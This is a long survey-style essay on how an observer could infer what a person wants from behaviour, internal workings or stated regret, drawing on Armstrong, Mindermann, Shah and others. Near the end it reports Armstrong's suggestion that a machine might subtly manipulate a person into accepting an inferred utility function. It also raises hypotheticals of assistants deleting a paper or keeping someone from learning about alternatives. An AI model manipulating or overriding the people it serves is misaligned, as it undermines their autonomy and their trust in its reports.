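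Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with the landing pad in one of nine places. They crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs that best fit their play were those of someone playing a slower game. The researchers used these beliefs to infer where each key press was meant to take the spacecraft, and had the computer choose the action that would take it there. With this help, the players landed much more often. On a scale of 1 to 7, their average rating of whether the game carried out their intended actions was 2.75 without the help and 5.25 with it.

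The players may not have believed that the game was slow. According to the paper, someone who knows the physics may lack the time to plan with it, and so use a simpler version. This distinction makes little difference for landing a spacecraft, since the same help works in both cases. But an assistant that explained the physics to correct a false belief would not help a player who already knows the physics and only lacks the time to plan with it.

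### Habits

Standard Boltzmann rationality treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a man who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but he takes route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows his reward and can't revise it, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day.

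Their alternative is to apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is the average total reward that the policy π earns. Better policies are still more likely, but the man picks one and keeps to it. Four mornings on route A then make it likely that his policy favours route A, and that he will take it again.

Treating the choice as a habit also changes what we can infer from it when the reward is unknown. Suppose there are just two routes and people choose the better one 88% of the time. If he makes a separate choice each morning, four mornings on route A make the odds nearly 3,000 to 1 that A is better for him. If he chose once and then stopped thinking about it, the odds are only about 7 to 1.

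Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recorded human play in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. It predicted people's actions far better than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a program trained on much more data to imitate people. It adapted to each player during a game lasting under three minutes. But they gave the model the reward, which is clear in a game about delivering soup. The reward is harder to know when watching a man walk to work, because he may take route A out of habit or because he likes the bakery on the way.

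### Limits on thinking

People also make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) represents this with a planner that improves its answer step by step but has a limited number of steps. The observer infers that number together with the person's goal.

Unlike standard noise, which is the same size in every problem, a limit on thinking does more harm in difficult ones. A chess player who looks three moves ahead can easily lose her queen to a trap six moves deep, but should notice an immediate threat. Leaving her queen where her opponent can take it on the next move is therefore better evidence that she wants to lose than falling into the trap. Jacob and colleagues tested the method on people's routes, what speakers meant, and human chess games. It matched or outperformed Boltzmann models,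 and the inferred limits were correlated with the players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

A commenter on Christiano's essay had suggested something similar, using an example in which a person has to say whether a distant digit of pi is even and gets shot in the foot if she is wrong. If she answers wrongly, an observer who assumes perfect rationality will conclude that she wanted to be shot. One who allows for limited computation will see that she couldn't work out the digit, and will learn more from a case where she can refuse to be shot. Another participant replied that most of the difficulty was now in the prior over goals and ways of thinking.

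This approach adds the assumption that people choose what they want when the problem is easy. The assumption works well for chess, but choosing between an exercise class and television takes almost no calculation. If a woman stays home to watch television, an observer who attributes mistakes only to a lack of thinking would conclude that this is what she wants, even if she wanted to go to the class.

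People can save effort on observing as well as on thinking. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) considers agents who also choose how closely to look before they act, and asks how an analyst could tell whether such an agent is maximising any utility.

### People who are still learning what they like

The work described so far assumes that the person's planner stays the same while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In one example, a film viewer tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are a poor guide to her tastes because she doesn't yet know them herself.

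They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may choose badly for a while, but her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses noisily according to her current estimate of the rewards, which approaches the truth.

An observer of a no-regret learner can find the best option by guessing each evening that her favourite is whatever she watched the evening before. Each guess falls short of the best option by exactly as much as her choice the evening before did. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and her choices fall short by at most f(T) in total over T evenings, the guesses fall short by at most 1 + f(T) in total.

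But no method is guaranteed to find how much better the best option is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer's total error about the rewards can grow in proportion to the number of evenings, because a viewer who ends up watching only thrillers may like them slightly more than comedies or far more. How often a Boltzmann learner still watches comedies reveals more about how much she prefers thrillers. The observer can choose the rewards that would produce the frequencies seen so far, provided the sum of the rewards is fixed in advance. The researchers prove a guarantee for this method and leave some related guarantees as conjectures.

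Both models replace the assumption that a person is rational now with the assumption that she eventually will be. They suit someone who is still exploring a film library. They are harder to apply to someone who has paid for a gym for ten years and never gone, unless we conclude that by now she must be getting what she wants.

### When a bias tells the observer more

A bias that the observer knows can even make a person's wishes easier to read, as the simulations in *Human irrationality* showed.

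To simulate the biases, Chan, Critch and Dragan started from the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next, and changed one part at a time. Changing the probabilities gives an optimist, or someone who overestimates her control over events. Changing the rewards gives someone who feels losses more strongly than gains. Cutting the calculation short gives a short-sighted person. They generated 20 random decision problems with 64 possible rewards each. For every bias except loss aversion, an informed observer learned more from 30 steps of biased behaviour than from 30 steps of rational behaviour, at some strength of the bias.

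Rational people with different wishes often do the same thing. In one driving example, a driver wants to move into a lane with two slower cars in it, and an observer wants to know which of four levels describes how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between the cars at all four levels. A short-sighted driver does the same if she doesn't care much about speed, but otherwise she leaves the road to overtake the car in front.

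The observer's remaining uncertainty shows how much it learned from each driver. Four equally likely levels give an uncertainty of log 4, or 1.386. After the observer watched the driver with the longest planning horizon, its uncertainty was 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. After it watched the most short-sighted driver, its uncertainty was 0.690, about the same as if two of the four levels had been ruled out.

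They also proved that the advantage can be as large as we like. Suppose one action has a reward of any whole number from 1 to N, and the other has a reward of 0. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever its reward. A Boltzmann person takes it with a different frequency for each reward, so an observer who knows her policy can work out the exact reward.

All this depends on knowing the bias. An observer who wrongly assumed noisy rationality sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. But knowing the type of bias without its strength was often enough to do much better than assuming noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, as when the observer confused ignoring everything beyond a certain point with discounting the future too steeply.

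Chan, Critch and Dragan explain that they had to simulate the people in these experiments, because testing the inferences on real people would require knowing what those people really wanted. The researchers could learn this only from what people do or say, and to interpret that, they would have to assume something about people's biases.

### Learning the planner from data

If we can't list people's biases, a machine might be able to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer whose only model of bias is hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant that believed this might delete the paper so that she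 could enjoy writing it again.

Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function as inputs and returns a policy. Its structure resembles the usual calculation of the best policy, in which each square's value depends on the squares around it, but training can change the details to produce a biased planner. The computer can also hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward until the planner's output matches what the person did.

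Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. Throughout, they assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and they penalise complicated planners. This still doesn't exclude an anti-rational planner, so they tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

The known-reward algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then holds the planner fixed and infers the rewards in the other tasks.

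The near-optimal algorithm has no known rewards, and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It works as follows:

1. Simulate a perfectly rational agent on random maps with random rewards, and train the planner to copy it.
2. Hold this planner fixed and infer a first set of rewards from the person's behaviour.
3. Starting from this planner and these rewards, adjust both together until they fit the behaviour better.

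The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Of the six simulated people, one was optimal, one was naive about her hyperbolic discounting, one was sophisticated about it, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that her moves would go as intended, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve. The algorithms received 8,000 policies per person, and the known-reward algorithm also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages below are based on the paper's results for each person.

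| Planner used for the inference | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Known-reward algorithm | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Near-optimal algorithm | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation for an optimal person | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Over all twelve people, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But much of the gain comes from not having to know in advance whether the person is noisy. An observer who knew that and picked the better fixed network each time would score 87 and 85, almost the same as the near-optimal algorithm. The clear exception is with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the known-reward algorithm scored about 99 and the Boltzmann network about 76.

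Shah and colleagues considered their findings mixed because a neural network plans inaccurately. For an optimal person, the exact calculation scored 98 and the two learning algorithms scored 87 and 89. The exact calculation misdescribes the naive discounter, but it still scored 96 for that person, compared with 91 for the known-reward algorithm. They concluded that the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This holds for the people without noise, but with noise the exact calculation did far worse than either learning algorithm.

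The near-optimal starting point was essential. Training the planner and rewards together from scratch, without it, reduced the average score from 86 to 3. Yet this method was the best at predicting what each of the twelve people would do on new maps with the same rewards. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the near-optimal algorithm. Choosing a method by how well it predicts behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the one that learned nearly worthless rewards.

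### Does a bias carry over?

The known-reward algorithm replaces an assumption about rationality with the assumptions that the observer is right about what the person wants in the training tasks and that the person makes the same mistakes in other tasks. Reddy's group relies on both assumptions too.

If the observer is wrong about what someone wants in the training tasks, the error carries over to all the other tasks. Suppose the observer assumes that a woman wants as much money as possible, but she keeps choosing the smaller sum because the rest goes to her sister. The observer will infer that she tends to pick the worse option, and will correct for that tendency when she later chooses a flat or a job.

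The assumption that biases carry over can also fail when the observer is right about the reward. Suppose a man's choices about money show that he halves the value of future money, and he refuses a dental treatment that would cause him 6 units of discomfort today. If he halves the value of future health too, he would refuse whenever the later benefit is less than 12 units. The benefit could then exceed the discomfort by up to 6, and an assistant might have good reason to press him. If he gives future health 90% of its full value, he would refuse only when the benefit is less than 6.7. The benefit could then exceed the discomfort by at most 0.7, and may well be smaller than the discomfort. We can't tell from his refusal and his choices about money which case is true.

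Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and expect people to have different biases in different tasks because they use different rules of thumb. Their tests couldn't show how much harm a change of task would do, because all the grids were of the same kind and each simulated person had the same bias on every one. We can be most confident about someone's reward in games and other small problems with a clear aim. Christiano was worried about decisions like how to design a city, and a bias measured in a game is least certain to carry over to such decisions.

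## Reading the reward from the agent's inner workings

Two programs that always act alike can work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only what an observer can learn from a policy, so an observer who can also see how the agent computes has evidence that the theorem doesn't cover. The observer still needs an assumption to connect those computations with what the agent wants.

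### A hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of Texas Hold'em between Alice and Bob. Each player has two private cards, and they share five on the table: the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her three kings and two tens. Of the 990 pairs Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or she can fold and let him win.

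She may want money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. In this hand, one reward is the negative of the other.

Alice calls. She might be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half, in which case she is trying to win money. Or she might be running one that estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half, in which case she is trying to lose money.

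A longer version, in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, combines the two estimates:

chance of winning = a × (estimate from the cards) + (1 - a) × (estimate from Bob's behaviour).

Suppose the cards give an estimate of 0.999 and Bob's confidence gives 0.2. Alice's choice then depends on a and on whether she calls when the chance is high or when it is low.

| | Relies on the cards (a = 1) | Relies on Bob's behaviour (a = 0) |
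|---|---|---|
| Calls if the chance is above a half | Calls | Folds |
| Calls if the chance is below a half | Folds | Calls |

Whether she calls or folds, two explanations remain, one for each goal. An observer who can read the program can look up which one is true.

With a human Alice, we could also watch what she does on other occasions, such as when she has seen Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but point out that interpreting those occasions also requires normative assumptions. The related post *Figuring out what Alice wants* describes a possible agent who loves Bob but acts in every situation exactly like someone who loves money.

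Even an observer who reads Alice's program and sees what she believes about Bob's hand has to assume that she tends to act to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she acts rationally, given her estimate of the hand. Without that assumption, the second program could belong to an anti-rational Alice who wants money and calls because she expects to lose.

### A short rule for a complicated reward

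Armstrong has also described a general rule for finding a reward inside a program. It searches the agent's code for three things:

1. a component that takes a history (everything the agent has done and observed) and returns a number;
2. a component that takes the first component and a history, and returns an action;
3. a guarantee that the agent always chooses its actions by running the second component on the first.

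If the rule finds all three, it returns the scoring component as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it returns a reward of zero everywhere.

Suppose two programs imitate the woman who books an exercise class and then watches television. One contains the reward and planner from the present-biased account of her evening, and the other contains those from the rational account. The two programs always behave the same way, but the rule returns a different reward for each.

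The rule might fit on a page, while the scoring component could be millions of lines long. This is possible because the rule doesn't describe the reward and only says where to find it, much as a short shelf mark can locate a very long book. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

K(reward) ≤ K(code) + K(rule) + a small constant.

If the agent's code already contains the reward, a short rule can extract it. A normative assumption can therefore be simple even when the reward it selects is complex. This partly answers Armstrong's own worry that excluding every nearly degenerate pair would more or less require writing out the intended pair by hand. But the observer needs access to the code, which contains information that the policy lacks.

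The rule can't work for every program. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. This limit applies to the guarantee. For any calculation Q, one can build an agent that runs one more step of Q before each action. The agent obeys its acting component until Q finishes and disobeys it from then on, so it always obeys if and only if Q never finishes. A rule that could check the guarantee for every agent could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

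Someone could also scramble the code so thoroughly that the rule doesn't find the components. The rule then returns zero, which means only that the search failed. An assistant that took the zero literally would treat the agent as indifferent to everything.

Even when the search succeeds, the reward it returns can have the wrong sign. A route planner might calculate the time each journey takes and choose the shortest. It has a scoring component and an acting component, so the rule would return journey time as its reward. An assistant that maximised this reward would make journeys longer. To prevent this, we would have to add a condition that the acting component favours high scores.

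Armstrong expects the rule to return zero for a human brain, which isn't divided into one component that scores histories and another that acts on the scores. He hopes for a more complicated rule that works on people. It could contain any number of assumptions about how humans work, because it wouldn't matter what it returned for other agents. He sees no reason in advance that it must be as complex as the reward it finds, though that leaves open whether anyone can write it.

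### Knowing the parts and knowing what they mean

Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, we can put the agent in any situation and see what it does, which gives us its policy. With white-box access, we can also follow its algorithm step by step, as if reading a program in which every name is a random string. Structured white-box access adds labels for what the parts do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

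Many algorithms produce the same policy, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm, so complete knowledge of one level doesn't determine the next. In a comment on *Learning human preferences*, Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI alignment, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't, unless we also had a function that took the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

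The degenerate pairs reappear when we try to label the modules. Suppose two modules receive observations and both feed into a third that picks the action. We can call either of the first two "beliefs" and the other "preferences". We can also redraw the boundaries so that the action selector contains almost the whole algorithm and the other modules only pass information along, which is much like the indifferent pair. If the preferences module contains almost everything instead, we get something like the greedy pair. To exclude such labellings, we need further assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

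In the poker programs, helpful variable names hide this problem. The estimate from the cards has a fairly clear meaning because it rises whenever Alice's hand improves, but the other estimate is just a number that falls as Bob looks more confident. If Alice takes his confidence for a bluff, a low number means she expects to win, and a program that folds on low numbers folds in order to lose. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests looking at how the number changes with experience. If Bob plays confidently and turns out to have a strong hand, a number that estimates Alice's chances of winning should be lower the next time he plays that way.

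An estimate that gets worse with experience is harder to interpret. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to get Alice to pick "dolphin", but her model of how he connects words leads her to pick "New York". Each round moves the model further from the truth. Perhaps she is trying to lose, and the model is really a list of what Bob doesn't mean. But if the model is part of a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it is more reasonable to say that she wants to win and misunderstands him.

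Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, treats the meaning of an internal symbol as an empirical question. He imagines an encyclopaedia in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. A short text in both Linear A and English would make the whole encyclopaedia useful. If the encyclopaedia were random symbols, the short text would have to contain all the knowledge itself. Similarly, a short rule for reading a person's wants from their brain would work only if the brain already stored those wants in an orderly form.

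*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* proposes judging an internal variable by how well it correlates with what it is supposed to represent. On this view, a thermostat has no belief about temperature because its internal variables correlate poorly with temperature in general environments. The test suits beliefs because we can turn over Bob's cards and compare them with Alice's estimate. It is harder to apply to a reward because nothing outside Alice shows what she wants. We could compare the variable with her choices, but then we would need to know her planner.

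An observer can also predict well with a wrong account of the agent's inner workings. In Armstrong's example, a person feels fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer could assume this person has a symbol for "cold" and use it to tell the temperature, even if the person has no such symbol.

### Looking for the reward in the brain

People often imagine a situation and judge some actions or outcomes better than others. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls such a mental model and its judgement a proto-preference. His normative assumption is that a person's proto-preferences, once combined, are her actual preferences. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists feelings of regret and trusted statements as other ways to learn about these models, but only direct access to the models can distinguish two algorithms with identical outputs.

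One participant was more optimistic about this approach than about any other, but expected most neuroscientists to say that they couldn't find such models within ten years. The participant also asked how an observer would know which models are the person's own. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain contains a model of his preferences, and an assistant shouldn't mistake them for hers. Armstrong admitted that his appeal to neuroscience was, for now, mainly in the realm of "science fiction superpowers".

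An observer could look instead for the signals that train the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which draws on Byrnes's work, divides the brain into two systems. One learns from experience, like an artificial neural network. The other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the first system's learning.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Butlin asks whether such signals would be a good target for an assistant. He uses "reward function" more narrowly than Armstrong and Mindermann do, to mean a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as valuable when learning. Food and some social contact have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books and particular friendships aren't in the function, because people have to learn to value them.

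Butlin sees some reason for optimism, because a life with high reward in this sense would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers claim, such a life would also include knowledge and new abilities.

His doubts are more serious. The brain has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives, so electrical stimulation might produce a high-reward life without any of these goods. If pleasure is the reward, life in a machine that simulated pleasant experiences would also have high reward. Brains also seem to use several systems for learning values. If these have different reward functions, a person has no single reward function, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice altogether.

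Even a clear signal might not match what the person wants. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes how an agent thinks without becoming the thing it mainly values. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may learn to look for rubbish and put it away without ever valuing the reward signal. *Human preferences as RL critic values* looks at a later stage of learning and identifies preferences with the values that the brain's critic assigns. In reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how good a situation or action is. The paper accepts that people acting from habit may not use the critic at all.

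According to *Reward Function Design*, the innate drives behind morality and self-image respond to a person's thoughts as well as her behaviour. If so, an observer would have to interpret her thoughts before working out the reward.

Suppose a scanner could measure all of this in the woman who skips her exercise class. It might find an innate dislike of effort, a critic that rates the class highly at noon and poorly in the evening, and a settled belief that exercise is good for her. An assistant would act differently depending on which of these it served. Butlin makes the same point about values in general and says we have to be precise about which kind an AI should learn. These kinds may also overlap in the brain. Armstrong notes that the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust, and in his pessimistic scenario preferences and biases share so much machinery that a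 few labelled examples can't separate them.

### Tests on trained networks

Researchers can inspect the full inner workings of an artificial network, which they can't do with a brain. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals on a small grid, using training data that didn't label the subgoals. The researchers then tried to predict the current subgoal from the network's internal activity, using simple formulas called linear probes. The probes were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% of the time from roughly the middle of the network onward. Their accuracy fell again near the output if the network had trained for more than 100,000 steps.

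This is evidence that a network can represent goals without being told about them, though the probes missed about half. The researchers could train and check the probes because they knew the real subgoals, but nobody has a list of correct answers for what a person wants. The subgoals also belonged to the agents whose behaviour the network was processing. As with Alice's model of Bob, finding a goal inside a network doesn't show that the network is pursuing it.

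Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that probes can measure goals objectively. In one study they discuss, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a network's activity whether it had been trained with sparse or frequent feedback, and took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. The classifier's results therefore depend on which networks count as examples of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how a probe could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a more detailed version, such as winning it within a certain number of minutes. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

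Their objection doesn't make probes useless, since a rough description of a goal is often enough. But if a tennis player could win quickly only by risking the match, an assistant helping her would need to know which goal she had.

Other researchers still infer a network's reward from its outputs. *IR$^3$* (2026) studies language models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It compares the trained model with an earlier baseline and assumes a Boltzmann relation between them:

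reward of an answer = log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for each prompt.

If training makes one answer 7.4 times as likely and leaves another unchanged, the first has a reward higher by 2. To estimate the rewards, the method mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the baseline, and trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The paper notes the usual ambiguity about rewards and doesn't claim to recover the exact one used in training. The method needs a copy of the model from before the training, which we don't have for a person.

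## Trusting what people say about their own choices

Nobody can read a person's reward from a brain scan, but people often tell us whether they got what they wanted. The woman who stayed in and watched television might say the next morning that she wishes she had gone to her class. In *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, Armstrong proposes a normative assumption based on such remarks: that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward. (He means felt regret, the emotion, and not the regret of a policy.)

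What we learn depends on what she regrets. If she says the film was dull, she is telling us about an outcome she didn't want. If she says "I knew it was a mistake when I turned on the television", she is also telling us that her planner failed. If we decide to trust her, this supports the present-biased account of her evening over the rational one. Without that trust, her words fit both accounts, because a rational woman might simply get a reward from saying them.

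### A sword or a phone

Armstrong works through a small example. A woman receives either a sword or an iPhone, with a 50% chance of each, and then says whether she is happy with her gift. She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. Four numbers describe her reward:

- a is how much more she values the sword than the phone, and is negative if she prefers the phone;
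- b is how much she likes saying "I'm happy" rather than "I'm unhappy", whatever she received;
- c is an addition to b that applies only when she has the sword;
- d is an addition to b that applies only when she has the phone.

The last three treat her words as sounds that she might like or dislike making. Saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" is worth b + c to her after the sword and b + d after the phone. A fully rational planner therefore produces her behaviour if b + c is at least 0 and b + d is at most 0, which we can write as

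c ≥ -b ≥ d.

A fully anti-rational planner picks the worse remark each time, so the inequalities turn round:

c ≤ -b ≤ d.

Neither condition includes a. She can't control which gift arrives, so nothing she does depends on which one she prefers. With b set to 0, the following combinations of made-up numbers all produce the same remarks.

| Planner | a | c | d | What the pair describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
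| Rational | +5 | +1 | -1 | She wants the sword and likes telling the truth |
| Rational | -5 | +1 | -1 | She wants the phone and likes lying about it |
| Anti-rational | +5 | -1 | +1 | She wants the sword, tries to lie about it and fails |
| Anti-rational | -5 | -1 | +1 | She wants the phone, tries to tell the truth and fails |

If we assume that her stated regret is accurate, she prefers the sword, so a can't be negative. This rules out the second and fourth rows. As Armstrong points out, the third row remains possible because she may be an anti-rational person who wants to hide her love of swords and is hopeless at lying.

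An assistant that only chooses her gifts can ignore this ambiguity, because she wants the sword in both of the remaining rows. The ambiguity matters if the assistant helps her with what she says, because in the third row the assistant would be helping her lie. The assumption also fixes only the sign of a, so her remarks don't show whether she values the sword slightly more than the phone or much more.

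### Letting her try for the sword

Now suppose she first chooses between two boxes. One has a 75% chance of containing the sword and the other a 25% chance, and a box without the sword contains the phone. Suppose also that her rewards for speaking are too small to affect which box she picks. If her remarks are the same as before, we can conclude that she chose rationally if she took the first box and anti-rationally if she took the second, because we have already assumed that she wants the sword.

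She now makes two kinds of decision, so we have to consider planners that are good at one and bad at the other. If she takes the first box, either she is rational throughout, or she is rational about boxes and anti-rational about words. The mixed planner needs extra code to treat the two kinds of decision differently, so a simplicity prior gives it less weight.

Simplicity couldn't do this before we trusted her, because the opposite account, in which she wants the phone and is anti-rational about everything, is about as simple as the sensible one. The regret assumption rules out that opposite account by fixing the sign of a.

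Repeating the experiment with other gifts strengthens the conclusion. If she keeps getting the things she later says she wanted, an observer who insists that she is generally anti-rational has to add an exception for each gift.

### When people don't mean what they say

The woman might be speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given her the present. She might even be talking about a different gift. Armstrong accepts that whether stated regret is accurate depends on the context in complicated ways.

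Suppose people who like a gift say so 95% of the time. People who dislike it claim to like it 10% of the time in private, but 90% of the time in front of the grandmother who chose it. Hearing "I'm happy with it" then multiplies the odds that the speaker likes the gift by 9.5 in private, but by only about 1.06 in front of the grandmother, so we learn almost nothing from it there. To measure these percentages, an observer would have to know which people really liked their gifts.

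Exceptions for context also weaken the argument from simplicity. Once the rule includes a long list of situations in which regret is insincere, an account with a strange planner may no longer be more complicated than the sensible one. Armstrong still thinks the assumption is somewhat useful, because stated regret is often correct, but he says we would need to understand regret much better to get the most out of the assumption.

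A commenter imagined a person with "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice. If she is unhappy with the sword because she wanted the phone, and unhappy with the phone because she wanted the sword, the assumption implies that a is both positive and negative. Armstrong also warns that without other assumptions to balance regret, we could end up with a machine that merely minimises it. Such a machine might do this by preventing her from finding out what else she could have had.

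A second post titled *Normative assumptions* explains why asking people which expressions of regret are genuine leads to a regress. Someone who can mislead us by saying "I am not racist" can also mislead us by saying that this statement was true. If we use a database of lies compiled by other people, we judge her opinions and biases by theirs. Armstrong thinks that a machine trained on many statements, and on statements about those statements, would learn something useful but probably fail hideously in unusual cases.

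Armstrong's partial solution is to start with emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. We would first choose the main emotions, such as shame, joy and doubt, and train a machine to recognise them. The machine would then use these categories to interpret people's answers and to ask questions. He concedes that the emotion labels are also human answers. He still expects the method to work better, because people's own categories reflect which parts of their behaviour they consider important.

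### Is testimony enough to rule out the degenerate pairs?

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's defence of simplicity, one participant argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann had looked for pairs that fit a person's policy, but an observer also hears people say things like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" and "no really, my reward function is not empty". The participant thought that fitting this evidence too would rule out the degenerate pairs, at least in familiar situations. They thought the method could even work on aliens from our own universe, if we took account of how the aliens probably evolved and what they said they valued. The theorem would still be a problem only for a mind picked at random from all possible minds.

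Armstrong replied that a person's claim is a speech act, and we need some way of knowing whether it is true. For example, saying "my reward function is not empty" is part of the person's policy, so the indifferent pair predicts that sentence perfectly while implying that it is false.

The participant is right that three ordinary remarks are enough to rule out these pairs, if we accept the normative assumption that the remarks are true. The sentence about the reward function rules out the indifferent pair. The sentence about exercising rules out the greedy pair, under which she always does the best thing available. "I'm glad I went" rules out the double-negative pair, which gives her a reward of -1 for everything she does. Kokotajlo liked the objection and agreed that it marked a real difference from physics, where the universe makes no statements about its own laws.

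### Combining many small preferences

Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9 is a plan for combining what people say with other evidence into a single utility function for one person. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of IRL in which the machine does most of the inference and people supply the right assumptions.

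Its basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison that a person makes in her own mental model between situations that differ in one respect. "I wish I was rich" is an example, and so is "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged". As with the proto-preferences in Armstrong's work on reading the brain, treating these as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. The plan has roughly four steps:

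1. Ask short hypothetical questions. A long or leading question can create a preference that the person didn't have before, so the questions should disturb her as little as possible.
2. Give each partial preference a weight for its strength, and reduce the weight in extreme cases, such as what to do if plants were conscious.
3. Group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
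4. Use her meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, to raise or lower the weights.

We can apply this to the exercise class with invented weights. At noon the woman prefers the class to television with a weight of 3, and in the evening she prefers television with a weight of 4. The sum favours television by 1. But she also says she doesn't want to let tiredness decide how she lives. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the evening preference, the sum favours the class by 1. A meta-preference doesn't automatically change the outcome, because if this one had reduced the evening weight only to 3.5, television would still have come out ahead.

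Statements are useful in this scheme when the person is likely to be honest about her mental model. This gives the machine a reason for each exception to the rule that people tell the truth. It discounts someone's thanks to a grandmother for a gift because they don't match what the speaker thinks of it. It could discount a remark in an unfamiliar situation for the same reason, which it couldn't do with only a list of exceptions.

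The agenda also removes preferences that depend on false beliefs. If someone wants to date a man only because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected, the machine keeps her wish to be happy and respected but steers her away from him.

One reader doubted that machine learning could do the third step. He valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have them, so he didn't see how an algorithm could extend his preference to every possible universe. Armstrong agreed that standard methods weren't ready, but thought the difficulty was working out what the person's concepts refer to.

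In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tried the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory preferences. He suspected afterwards there might be a cleaner way to combine those preferences. *Toy model #6* adds an explicit role for rationality, which the agenda had left to people's meta-preferences. When two preferences conflict, we can use another short hypothetical question to find out how the person would choose between them.

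A person may reject the preferences a machine infers for her. Armstrong expects that almost all of us would answer "no!" if a machine told us "this is what you really prefer", partly because we dislike having values imposed on us. Involving people in building the utility function might help. He also suggested that if we were confident the utility function was safe, we might want the machine to subtly manipulate the person towards accepting it. A reader objected that people who found out would trust the machine less and rebel more. Manipulation also fits poorly with a method that relies on what people say, because the person's refusal is itself a statement about her preferences.

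### Steiner's doubts

Charlie Steiner likes the agenda more than most proposals of its kind. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he compares it with early work on image recognition, when researchers hand-designed the features a program should look for. Larger models with more computing power and almost no hand-designed features eventually did much better. He thinks the agenda has too many parts that people designed to make sense to other people.

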